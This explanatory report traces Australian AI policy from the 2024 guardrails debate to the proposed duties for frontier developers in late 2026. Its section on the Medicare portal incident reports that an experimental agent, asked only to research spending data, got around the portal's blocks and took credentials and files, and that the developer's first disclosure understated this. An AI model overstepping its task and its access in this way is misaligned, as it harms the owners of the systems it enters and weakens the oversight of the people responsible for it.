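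Other respondents thought the definitions were too loose. The Reserve Bank of Australia asked for clarity on both high-risk and general-purpose AI in its *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024) suggested a whitelist of beneficial uses, such as cybersecurity, that would not count as high-risk. It argued that defenders need AI to keep up with increasingly sophisticated attacks. This concern is reasonable, but a system with a good purpose can still do harm, since a security tool that watches for intruders may also monitor everything staff do.

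AI safety advocates objected in *Mandatory Guardrails* that a single set of guardrails for all high-risk AI would regulate some systems too heavily and others too lightly. They also thought the four-week consultation was too short. Their first point seems right, at least for the extremes. A complaints process is vital for a CV scanner, but it does little about a model that could help someone build a weapon. The department said it would tailor the guardrails to different kinds of AI, but it had not worked out how, apart from the extra testing and disclosure for general-purpose models.

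A Senate inquiry heard similar arguments at the same time. The Financial Services Council warned against adding red tape for companies in industries that already had rules for the same risks. The Digital Industry Group and the Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, wanted the government to start with existing laws and then look for gaps. Finlay gave the example of discrimination law, which applies regardless of the technology used.

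The Human Rights Law Centre preferred a law like the EU's because it would force companies to document their systems and disclose how they work. The Kingston AI Group opposed a fixed set of legal requirements. It proposed an audit body that could adapt quickly and hold AI companies to what they say about their products, since most of the industry is overseas. The weakness is that a company could avoid trouble by promising very little.

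### The Senate committee's case for an AI Act

The Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report on 26 November 2024 (Burrett, Gordon and colleagues, 2024, *Increased AI regulation?*). The committee, which was separate from the 2026 joint committee, had a chair from Labor, the governing party. Its first recommendation was an economy-wide AI Act for high-risk uses.

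The committee rejected the option of only amending existing laws, for much the same reasons as the department. It saw merit in a framework law, but worried that some rights would "fall through the cracks" if the government reformed one field at a time. It also thought Parliament would struggle to keep updating so many separate laws as the technology changed. The committee accepted that an AI Act could duplicate existing rules, but judged that consistent coverage was worth the risk. It still expected the government to amend existing laws where necessary, including workplace laws.

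The committee wanted high-risk AI to be defined by the principles plus an explicitly non-exhaustive list of examples. The principles could cover new uses, and the list would give companies more certainty about familiar ones. The Law Council and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, both supported this combination.

The committee also wanted the list to include general-purpose models. According to AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’*, this would classify AI tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI as high-risk. Some large technology companies had opposed this, partly because of the burden of compliance. The committee replied that a company with the resources to develop such a model could afford to comply.

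That reply is convincing for Google, but less so for a small firm or university with a modest general-purpose model. The committee's other reasons also varied in strength. It complained about secrecy, the use of copyrighted and personal data, the companies' market power and their evasive answers at its hearings. The guardrails would help with secrecy by requiring developers to disclose their data sources, but would do little about market power, which is a matter for competition law.

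### The Coalition senators' dissent

McGrath and Reynolds, the two senators from the Liberal–National Coalition, then in opposition, disagreed with much of this. In *Dissenting report*, they said they would accept an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that the government could not fill by amending existing laws. They argued mainly that an AI Act would inevitably reduce private-sector productivity when Australia's productivity growth was close to stagnant. They also cited forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy.

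The senators did not estimate how much an AI Act would reduce that benefit. The effect would depend on how many systems counted as high-risk. The department had argued that clear rules would increase public trust and so encourage companies to adopt AI. Neither side had much evidence about the likely effect in Australia.

Both sides wanted to amend some existing laws and could accept an AI Act in some circumstances, so the dispute over the law itself was narrower than it looks. They disagreed about how much amendments could achieve. If the department was right that many existing laws don't apply to developers before they sell a system, the senators' test might well have led to a new law, at least for developers.

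The senators thought a list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the principles were good enough. Good principles would cover the same uses, but the list was also meant to save companies from having to work out for themselves whether a use was high-risk, which can be very uncertain, as the rostering example shows.

They also opposed the committee's recommendation that high-risk AI should include uses affecting people's rights at work, describing it as a blanket restriction on a whole sector. The committee's wording was narrower and would probably have left out the payroll system, for example, since filling in a form from existing records rarely affects anyone's rights. The disagreement over surveillance was real, however. McGrath and Reynolds rejected one submission's description of keystroke and email monitoring as dehumanising and incompatible with fundamental rights.

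Although they were cautious about regulation, they called the government's "complete inaction" on AI a disgrace and complained that it had done nothing in the ten months since it admitted that existing laws were inadequate. That was unfair, because the government had just consulted on detailed rules, though it had not yet legislated any. The complaint is also hard to reconcile with their preference for amending laws one field at a time, which the department expected could be a slower way to cover the economy.

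The Australian Government (2026) formally responded to the committee on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the final report. It had already set aside the binding guardrails in the National AI Plan, and it replied that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with the risks of AI.

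## The 2025 National AI Plan and its reliance on existing law

Scott Morrison's Coalition government released Australia's first national AI plan, *Australia’s AI Action Plan* (2021), in June 2021. The plan aimed to speed up the development and adoption of AI, with $124.1 million from that year's budget, according to the Australian Government's *Action plan positions Australia to be a global leader in artificial intelligence* (2021). The Labor government kept this economic ambition in its own plan in December 2025, but by then it also had to decide what to do about the binding guardrails it had proposed in 2024.

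### Goals and spending

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) has three goals, with three actions under each. The first goal is to capture the economic opportunity by attracting investment and supporting Australian AI companies. The second is to spread the benefits, for example by training workers and helping small businesses adopt AI. The third is to keep Australians safe by reducing harm, promoting responsible practices and working with other countries on common standards. Defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies have separate arrangements.

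Much of the first goal concerns data centres. Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced Australian data centre investments that could grow to more than $100 billion. Data centres used about 2% of the main grid's electricity in 2024, and the market operator expected their demand to triple by 2030. The government promised national principles for data centres and said it would explore coordinating approvals for projects that met them.

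The plan's headline figure of more than $460 million is funding that the government had already committed or made available. About $362 million is research grants. The rest is $47 million for postgraduate scholarships, $39.9 million for the wider AI industry, including the National AI Centre, and $17 million to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. The plan also mentions $1 billion for critical technologies, not only AI, and $950 million of AI-related activity that businesses had registered for a research tax incentive.

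### What happened to the guardrails

The word "guardrails" does not appear in the plan, even in its references. The department relied instead on existing laws and regulators, and pointed businesses to the six voluntary practices.

In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, the law firm MinterEllison took the plan as confirmation that Australia would have neither a standalone AI Act nor the mandatory guardrails. The legal academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called it "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*

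The 2025 National AI Plan replaced the voluntary guardrails without explicitly rejecting them, and it left room for new laws. The department called the plan a starting point and promised decisive action, where necessary, as new frontier systems emerged. If bad actors or broader harms required more regulation, it wrote, the government would "not hesitate to intervene". The duties announced in November 2026 are a clear change of approach, but they don't contradict the plan's wording.

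The plan also gives no reason for dropping the proposal. The Productivity Commission made the fullest published argument for dropping it, but the plan does not cite the Commission.

### The Productivity Commission's case for a pause

In August 2025, the Productivity Commission's interim report urged the government to pause work on the guardrails. According to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*, the government was then preparing to regulate AI, possibly through an AI Act and bans on the riskiest uses. techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* reported that the commission would still have allowed the guardrails where existing law could not deal with a harm and a new technology-neutral law was not possible.

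The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), came out on 19 December, about two weeks after the National AI Plan. The government had already shelved the guardrails, so the commission no longer needed to ask for a pause. It welcomed the plan and recommended that the government treat any AI-specific regulation as a last resort, naming both the guardrails and the European Union's AI Act.

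The commission thought the ten guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance, but it had three objections to making them compulsory:

- The proposal covered all high-risk uses without first checking how well existing laws, or new technology-neutral ones, could deal with the risks.
- It would have treated general-purpose models above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could include common tools such as ChatGPT and Claude.
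- The guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and risk management, and so would not directly prevent harm. Makers of medical devices, for example, already had similar requirements and would face extra costs for little benefit.

The point about duplication is strong for medical devices but weaker for hiring or rental applications, where developers have few such requirements. The commission also noted that many large organisations said they already followed practices like the guardrails. If so, a legal duty would have added relatively little work for them, and most of the extra work would have fallen on companies that were doing less.

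The commission also argued that the prospect of regulation alone can discourage investment. The Australian Information Industry Association told it that companies were waiting to see what the government would do. The software company MYOB wanted to know the status of the guardrails, their timing and who would be legally responsible. Montu, a healthcare company, worried about overreach but added that a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". These comments show that companies wanted a decision, though not necessarily one against legislation.

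The commission used the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, as evidence on the cost of regulation. It cited studies finding that European firms cut data storage by 26% relative to American firms, technology venture investment fell by 24%, and the number of new apps entering the global market halved. However, the privacy law applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, whereas the guardrails would have covered high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The commission cautioned that most of the evidence was short-term.

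Other countries had no standard approach for Australia to copy. The commission found that countries and US states producing 49% of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had passed no AI-specific law. Those with broad laws accounted for 35%, and those with narrow laws for 16%. It put California's 2025 law on frontier AI in the narrow group. The commission's criticisms of economy-wide rules are much weaker against this kind of law, which applies to only a few companies.

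### How the commission reached $116 billion

The commission estimated that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over ten years, which it equated to an extra $116 billion in GDP. It first estimated the gain in multifactor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, by multiplying the share of economic activity that AI would affect by the improvement in that activity.

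The economist Daron Acemoglu had used the same method to estimate a gain of only 0.53% over a decade for the United States. The commission thought this was too pessimistic and changed two of his assumptions.

1. Share of activity: Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those. The commission kept the 20% but raised the 23% to 70%, because computing costs are falling and companies can buy ready-made tools. The 70% is the midpoint between 50% for custom-built systems and 90% for ready-made ones. Multiplying 20% by 70% gives 14% of activity.
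2. Improvement: Acemoglu estimated that AI would save 21.5% of the labour in affected tasks. As labour is only about half of the cost of production, this raised productivity in those tasks by 11.5%. The commission assumed that half of AI uses would save capital too, such as office space and laptops, which increased the figure to 16.4%.
3. Multifactor productivity: 14% multiplied by 16.4% is 2.3%.
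4. Labour productivity and GDP: The commission divided 2.3% by labour's 53% share of income to get 4.3%. Australia's GDP in 2023–24 was $2.67 trillion, and 4.3% of that is about $116 billion, or $4,400 per person.

The $116 billion is a percentage of one year's GDP, so it is best read as extra output per year by the end of the decade, not as a total over ten years. It assumes that AI will be profitable for 70% of the tasks it could affect. At 50%, the same calculation gives about $83 billion. The commission called its GDP figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate and acknowledged considerable uncertainty. Estimates of the multifactor productivity gain in the studies it reviewed ranged from 0.5% to 13%.

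A bigger problem with using the number in this debate is that the calculation leaves out regulation. It estimates what AI might add to the economy, not how much of that gain the guardrails would have prevented. If they had reduced the gain by 1%, the cost would have been about $1.2 billion a year, and at 25% it would have been $29 billion. The commission did not say which was closer. In June 2026, well after the government had shelved the guardrails, the commission's chair, Danielle Wood, was still citing an estimated gain of about 4%, according to CommBank's *AI, investment and regulatory reform key to lifting Australia’s flat productivity* (2026).

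### How unions, researchers and safety groups replied

Business groups generally agreed with the commission that the government should review existing laws before making new rules. Most of the opposition came from unions, researchers, and groups concerned with safety.

The unions' disagreement was partly about workplace law. Enterprise agreements in Australia must require employers to consult staff about major changes that are likely to affect them significantly. The Australian Council of Trade Unions and the United Workers Union told the commission that this was not enough for AI, while employer groups thought it was. The media workers' union, MEAA, also questioned the focus on productivity. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) called the assumption that higher productivity leads to higher real wages "increasingly tenuous". The $116 billion figure could still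 be right, but a weaker link between productivity and wages would affect how much risk workers should accept in return for the gain.

The research centre ADM+S argued that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply to them. It wanted an overarching AI law partly to make those laws work. For example, the testing and records required by the guardrails could have given a rejected job applicant evidence for a discrimination case. The Productivity Commission replied that not all existing laws need this kind of help. That is true, but some might.

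As a compromise, the Human Technology Institute suggested that the government carry out a quick, high-level review of existing law while it continued to work on the guardrails. The commission objected that the government would be designing the guardrails without knowing where the gaps in existing law were. This is a real drawback, although the government could have revised a draft as the reviews came in. Waiting for every review to finish also has drawbacks, especially when there is no deadline.

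Good Ancestors and Global Shield Australia, two groups that work on severe risks, were among those that opposed delaying mandatory rules. Many of these opponents thought AI was developing too fast for the public to go without dedicated legislation. Good Ancestors also worried that regulators might not understand the technology well enough to keep up. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) warned that delaying safeguards could expose people to significant harm. The commission agreed that the work was urgent and said any reviews not yet under way should begin immediately.

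### Finding gaps and filling them

Under the National AI Plan, regulators report any gaps they find in existing law to the AI Safety Institute, which shares its knowledge of the technology with ministers and other regulators. Ministers can then propose targeted changes to the law. The commission described four kinds of gap that a review might find.

| Gap | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
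| AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common | Fake sexual images of real people | A new law that applies regardless of the technology |
| A law covers the harm but may not apply to AI | Uncertainty over which company is the "manufacturer" of an AI product | Clearer definitions |
| The law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely | Fraud | Better enforcement or higher penalties, and an AI-specific law if those fail |
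| The law applies, but it is hard to establish who is liable | Harm that involves a developer, a deployer and a user | A decision about who should be responsible |

The law on fake sexual images shows the approach at its best. These images used to be difficult and expensive to make, so the law barely addressed them. Then AI made them cheap, and they spread online. In 2024, Parliament amended the Criminal Code to make it an offence to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The offence will still apply if someone invents a new way to make the images. However, it applies to the person who shares the image, not the company that built the tool. In the National AI Plan, the government was still considering further restrictions on "nudify" apps.

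Other gaps take longer to fill. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, reviewed its legislation and found it largely suitable for AI. But it found that terms such as "manufacturer" might need changing, and many of its findings called for more review or consultation. Treasury found a similar problem with "manufacturer" in consumer law. The National AI Plan said the government would consult the states on clarifying that law and make the changes "when appropriate".

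Relying on existing law works best when a regulator already has authority over a company and knows its industry. If a hospital buys an AI system to read X-rays, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) can regulate the supplier, and the hospital has its own legal duties to patients, so both the supplier and the hospital can be asked to explain when something goes wrong.

Suppose an overseas company is still training a model, and during a test its agent gets into an Australian hospital's patient records. No organisation in Australia has supplied or used the model. Privacy law may require the hospital to tell its patients about the breach, but that wouldn't make the developer's testing safer. Hacking is a crime, but the offence usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and perhaps nobody at the company intended the agent to break in. If the developer doesn't report the incident and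 the hospital doesn't notice it, no regulator will know there is a gap in the law to report.

A foreign company that sells a chatbot to Australians must comply with Australian consumer law, wherever it trained the model. The gap in existing law is mostly with models that have no customers yet, and with harm to people who aren't customers. The commission's method was likely to miss both, because the commission asked reviewers to start with the ways people use AI and then assess the extra risk of each use. An unreleased model may not have any uses to assess. The Medicare portal incident, about six months after the plan came out, involved an unreleased model.

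Under the plan, the government's existing crisis management framework would guide the response to a major AI incident, and officials would consider how the framework should handle harm from AI. This would help agencies work together once they knew about an incident, but it did not require developers to report one.

### The AI Safety Institute without powers

The AI Safety Institute was the only new body in the plan with a clear responsibility for AI models themselves. The Australian Government announced it in November 2025, shortly before the plan, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. It was due to start work in early 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan*.

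The institute's work covers "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built and trained it, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses an AI system. To address upstream risks, it would test models, publish research and work with similar institutes overseas. Its role in downstream harms would mostly be to help existing regulators.

The November announcement suggested an enforcement role for the institute, saying it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The plan, published soon afterwards, described a more modest role of giving independent advice to the regulators that enforce the law. In April 2026, the Australian Government confirmed that the institute "will not be a regulator".

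As first designed, the institute had no announced power to make a company hand over a model, answer questions or fix a problem. It could test a released model much as any other customer could, but it would need the company's cooperation to test one before release or see the developer's own safety results. A developer might willingly share good results but withhold worrying ones, which the government most needs to see.

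The government gave the institute $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, about $7.5 million a year, and $7.9 million a year after that. The four-year total is less than the plan's $47 million for postgraduate scholarships. The institute's funding is enough for a small team of specialists, who could make advice to ministers much better informed.

### The same approach in April 2026

In its response to the Senate committee, tabled on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government answered the recommendation for an AI Act together with eleven others under the heading of safety and regulation. It did not explicitly say whether it accepted the recommendation, but its reliance on existing law made it fairly clear that it did not.

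The National AI Plan described a "comprehensive regulatory approach" as essential. It used the phrase to mean the combined effect of Australia's laws on privacy, online safety, consumer protection, discrimination, work and other subjects, with targeted changes where necessary.

Some of those changes are substantial. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. A lender that relies on a credit-scoring system would have to disclose this, whether or not the system uses AI. This rule provides some of the transparency the guardrails would have required, but it does not require anyone to test the system. The government had also committed to a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing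 a range of online harms to their users.

The government said it was monitoring the risks of frontier AI and considering where it would need to do more. It gave more than a dozen examples of its work on AI safety and regulation, but none imposed a general duty on developers to secure a model during training or to report what the model did. The planned principles for data centres were still voluntary. Albanese promised mandatory national standards three and a half months later.

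## Why the government turned to legislation in 2026

Albanese promised mandatory AI standards on 15 July 2026, eight weeks before OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had got into the Medicare statistics portal. The incident therefore can't explain the decision to legislate, but it may well be why the planned law now includes safety duties for frontier developers, which Albanese did not propose in July.

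### What Albanese promised in July

Albanese's July speech was mostly about bargaining power. AI companies need land and energy, and Australia has a lot of both, so he thought the government could set conditions before the companies built their data centres. Renegotiating afterwards would be much harder. He compared this with social media, which Australia banned for under-16s long after the platforms had become powerful, and asked his audience to imagine that the world had acted a decade earlier.

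He also wanted the conditions in one national framework. Until then, he said, the government had responded to AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", which fairly describes the National AI Plan. He thought this was natural because AI affects every minister's work. But he thought the technology now needed the kind of coordination governments developed for civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s.

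Large data centres came first. The government had published its expectations for them in March 2026, but only as guidance, as Webb and colleagues point out. The AI Standards legislation would turn these into legal obligations for the next generation of large data centres:

- Energy: Operators would underwrite new power supply, meaning that they take on the financial risk of getting it built. They would put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and pay their full share of connection costs so that households and other businesses don't.
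- Demand: They would reduce their power use when the grid needs it, according to the media release that Albanese and two other ministers issued that day.
- Water: They would minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure.
- Location: The federal government would work with the states and territories to put data centres in suitable places, with input from local communities and without displacing new housing.

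A data centre runs all night, so its owner could pay for a solar farm that produces enough energy over a year and still leave the grid short after dark. Albanese said the energy rule would also require companies to build "firming", which means backup such as batteries, but he gave no figures. Companies that met the rules would get faster approvals and a simpler way to show that they comply.

Copyright was the other early priority. Albanese wanted artists to control both the price of their work and its use in AI training. He admitted that no country had got this right yet and did not explain how artists would exercise that control. A law would be hardest to apply to models trained overseas, where developers may already have used Australian work.

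The new Office of AI works with the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister for the digital economy, Andrew Charlton. Other ministers kept their own areas. The Attorney-General still handled the consultation on copyright, for example, and the employment minister still dealt with employers and unions. PM&C's *Office of AI* gives the office the jobs of designing and legislating the standards and helping to "unlock AI training in Australia". These two jobs are fairly compatible while the standards are about power and water, but less so once the same law has to restrain the companies the office is trying to attract.

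### How little he said about frontier safety

Albanese used the word "frontier" once in the speech, when he said the government was serious about attracting frontier AI investment. He also warned that extremists and foreign governments were already using AI to make propaganda, that chatbots could pose risks to children, and that defence and security agencies had to prepare for rapid change. But he did not propose testing the most capable models, securing them during training or reporting incidents to the government.

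The ministers went slightly further in their media release. They said the standards would streamline compliance checks for energy, water and safety requirements, and they promised a set of consumer safety priorities. The government released these on 20 July, according to Baker McKenzie. The priorities came under a separate heading from the AI Standards.

The Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* supported Albanese on copyright but argued that the standards must also cover AI systems themselves, particularly those used in government decisions, health, justice and defence. Even this criticism was largely about where organisations use AI. How an unreleased model behaves during training was still a fairly specialised concern in Australian politics, although such a model had got into a government portal less than four weeks before the speech.

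### The Medicare portal incident

In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It asked an agent based on the model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything.

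The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregate figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Parliament, puts the access at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is probably why Albanese and many news reports give the earlier date.

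OpenAI said the agent got around the portal's blocks, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own (*OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached medical records. The portal is separate from the main Medicare system, which the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said was not compromised "in any way". He called the impact relatively minor.

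It then took more than three months for the public to find out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team sees the email | 84 |
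| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises | 102 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It found the incident only by searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. It started that search after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other services, which made headlines in July. The need for that search explains much of the first 54 days, but not why OpenAI then took another four weeks to send an email.

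OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses. Services Australia checked that inbox in a "daily sweep", so the message sat there for about a day and a half. Its staff then spent several days confirming the problem and strengthening the system. That was reasonable for an ordinary tip-off about a weak website, but this case was much less ordinary. The news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the response to major cyber incidents.

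OpenAI's first account was also too reassuring. The company wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but nineteen days later it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. The government may have been too reassuring as well. When it announced the incident, Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other public bodies, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared to be "entirely normal". As far as anyone has reported, the agent got only public information from them, but it also tried and failed to get non-public data, which most people would not call normal.

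Albanese made the announcement in New York after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government and criticised how it had done so, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026). The portal was outdated, and the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. By the end of the month the government had ordered departments to urgently review the security of their other outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

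In its apology, OpenAI admitted that it should have responded better. It offered support to the affected agencies, money for cyber defences from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to draw lessons from the incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to the Joint Select Committee in October. According to Xinhua, he said staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in ways it wasn't supposed to, and that OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework for such incidents.

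### The Rapid Review

PM&C published the review's terms of reference on 24 September, the day the incident became public. They covered five subjects: reporting requirements for AI incidents, how government agencies share information and escalate problems, AI companies' obligations to notify and cooperate, whether existing offences and penalties are adequate, and the security of government networks.

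PM&C led the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) also lists the Office of AI. These bodies knew the facts and could work quickly, and the government responded in less than seven weeks. But the review was not independent, because Services Australia was helping to examine its own response and PM&C was already designing the law that the review would inform.

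On 10 November, the government released the 18 recommendations but withheld the findings and the full report, as Bot Mutiny noted, citing the Guardian. PM&C has since put the full report on its website. The report has no publication date, so its exact release date is unclear, but it came out within the four weeks after the recommendations. Companies and journalists who responded to the November announcement on the day it was made did not have the reasoning behind it.

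In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, PM&C found that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, though it thought the company had been constructive since then. The department argued that market incentives push companies to develop more capable systems quickly, and that regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety", with meaningful consequences for harmful conduct. It expected more incidents of this kind and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since disclosed comparable ones outside Australia.

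PM&C also criticised the government. Agencies had good, well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks, but not for recognising a new kind of incident with no attacker in the usual sense. Staff weren't sure whether this was one, so nobody considered its wider implications early on. This explains the nine days better than carelessness does. A security team can fix a weak website without asking whether a foreign company has lost control of an experimental model, but ministers would have wanted that question answered first.

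Many of the 18 recommendations concern the government's own preparations, including AI training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer government systems accessible from the public internet. Agencies in charge of national crisis plans are to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could change the hazards they plan for, and the AI Safety Institute is to consider what capacity it needs for research and model evaluation. Other recommendations ask the government to consider compulsory incident reporting and to examine changes to the criminal law.

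The remaining recommendations concern relations with frontier companies. PM&C suggested exchanging staff with them and working with OpenAI's Australian task force. It also wanted the government to keep encouraging these companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, "to maximise leverage" over them. This applies the bargaining argument from the July speech to safety. The argument has some force, since a company with billions of dollars of equipment in Australia has more to lose from a dispute with the government. But the companies can also gain leverage over the government if it comes to depend on their investment.

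### The Joint Select Committee and its October letter

The parliamentary committee on AI was the Coalition's idea. When both Houses agreed to set it up on 20 August, three Coalition frontbenchers said they were pleased that the government had backed "the Opposition's initiative" (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). They expected the committee to look at national security, productivity, living standards, control over data and whether existing laws were adequate. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by then but had not told the government, so the incident did not prompt the committee or the July speech.

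Labor MP Jo Briskey chairs the committee, with Liberal senator Jonno Duniam as co-chair. Its full report was due by 30 November, but it sent Albanese early advice by letter in October. By then, the Medicare incident was prominent in its thinking. The committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. That condition would help with future Australian training centres, but not with models trained elsewhere, even if their agents visit Australian websites.

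The committee also asked for an immediate review of how the government protects its data, more investment in AI infrastructure under Australian control, and copyright rules that give creators control and payment. It proposed a permanent parliamentary inquiry that could quickly review new AI regulation. Briskey said that not every member agreed with the overall approach, but that they had reached consensus on the letter.

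The independent senator David Pocock then complained that the Prime Minister's office had vetted the letter before the committee sent it. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), AAP saw a marked-up copy. A senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Pocock feared the government was using the committee for a political purpose instead of letting it scrutinise policy. Briskey and Duniam insisted the committee was still working independently.

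The markings show that the office saw the letter in advance and commented on it, but not that the committee changed a recommendation as a result. A committee advising the Prime Minister shouldn't need the Prime Minister's staff to check its advice, though, and the episode makes it harder to read the letter as a purely parliamentary view.

### Weighing the explanations

The best-supported explanation for the July promise is that the government wanted to attract data centres with public consent. Albanese spoke of AI's "social licence", meaning the public's willingness to accept an industry, and Charlton called a clear and enforceable social licence fundamental. In an August speech to the Business Council of Australia, Albanese said he wanted investment in frontier AI and large training centres, but that the country had to protect that social licence, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister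 wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026).

Politicians tend to give the reasons that sound best, so these statements don't prove why the government acted, but they closely match the content of the July programme. Its rules are roughly what a government would write if it expected residents to object to higher power bills, water shortages and competition for housing land. The programme started with water infrastructure, which suggests that dangerous models were not the government's main worry.

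Global AI suppliers were also pressing the government for regulatory certainty, according to Computer Weekly. It said Anthropic, which had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in April to explore setting up operations in Australia, had reportedly made its planned investments there depend on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations. The Productivity Commission had cited a similar concern about uncertainty when it argued for pausing binding guardrails. By July the government had concluded almost the opposite, that it could reassure investors by settling the rules.

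Public distrust of AI is harder to separate from the government's wish to win consent, because people who already trust the technology need little persuading. Albanese wanted the standards to build Australians' "confidence and trust in AI". The New Daily (2026) reported that the speech followed months of pressure from the technology industry and from advocates worried about rapid economic change. On the ABC's *7.30*, Sarah Ferguson asked whether "voter angst" about jobs, communities and safety was behind the switch to more central control. Albanese, in *Television interview*, answered that change was happening anyway, and that the government could either leave it without control or regulation or try to shape it. Distrust seems a likely motive, but a politician's choice of words and an interviewer's question are weak evidence of how much it mattered.

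The Medicare incident matters much more to the November package, because it very likely shaped the content of the planned duties. Less than seven weeks after the incident became public, the government added six duties for frontier developers to its plans, including rapid incident reporting and security controls. OpenAI had reported the incident late and had poor control during training. PM&C had also written in the review's terms of reference that its work would inform the AI Standards.

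The government might have included frontier safety in the law even if the agent had never touched an Australian website. OpenAI's agents had already attacked other organisations in July, and reports of similar problems at OpenAI and Anthropic continued, so officials drafting an AI law in late 2026 would have had reason to consider the issue anyway. But those incidents involved other people's systems. An intrusion into a system with Medicare in its name was bound to get more attention in Australia, however minor the damage.

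The July decision probably also affected the response to the incident. Albanese had already promised a law and set up an office to design it, so the government could add new duties to that law. Otherwise, it might have settled for a review and a stern call to Altman. Information Age wrote that the incident gave the government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation, which seems about right.

Cross-party pressure is the weakest explanation for the original decision, since the Coalition's committee came five weeks after the speech. In 2024, Coalition senators had complained about government inaction on AI but wanted an AI Act only as a last resort. The October letter requesting independent checks on AI companies came four weeks before the November announcement, so it could have influenced the plan for independent evaluation. However, the adviser's notes suggest that ideas may have passed in both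 directions between the Prime Minister's office and the committee.

The committee more plausibly made legislation less politically risky to attempt. Because Duniam had publicly warned that the government had limited time to act, the Coalition would find it harder to argue that Labor was rushing. But agreeing on a letter of advice is a much smaller commitment than voting for a bill, and the government had not yet written a bill.

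## The six duties proposed for frontier AI companies

So far the six duties exist only as short descriptions, because the government is still writing the bill that would contain them. As Bot Mutiny lists them, citing the Guardian, a frontier AI company would have to:

- keep security controls in place through every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from its models
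- allow independent evaluation of its models
- rapidly notify the Australian government of incidents
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

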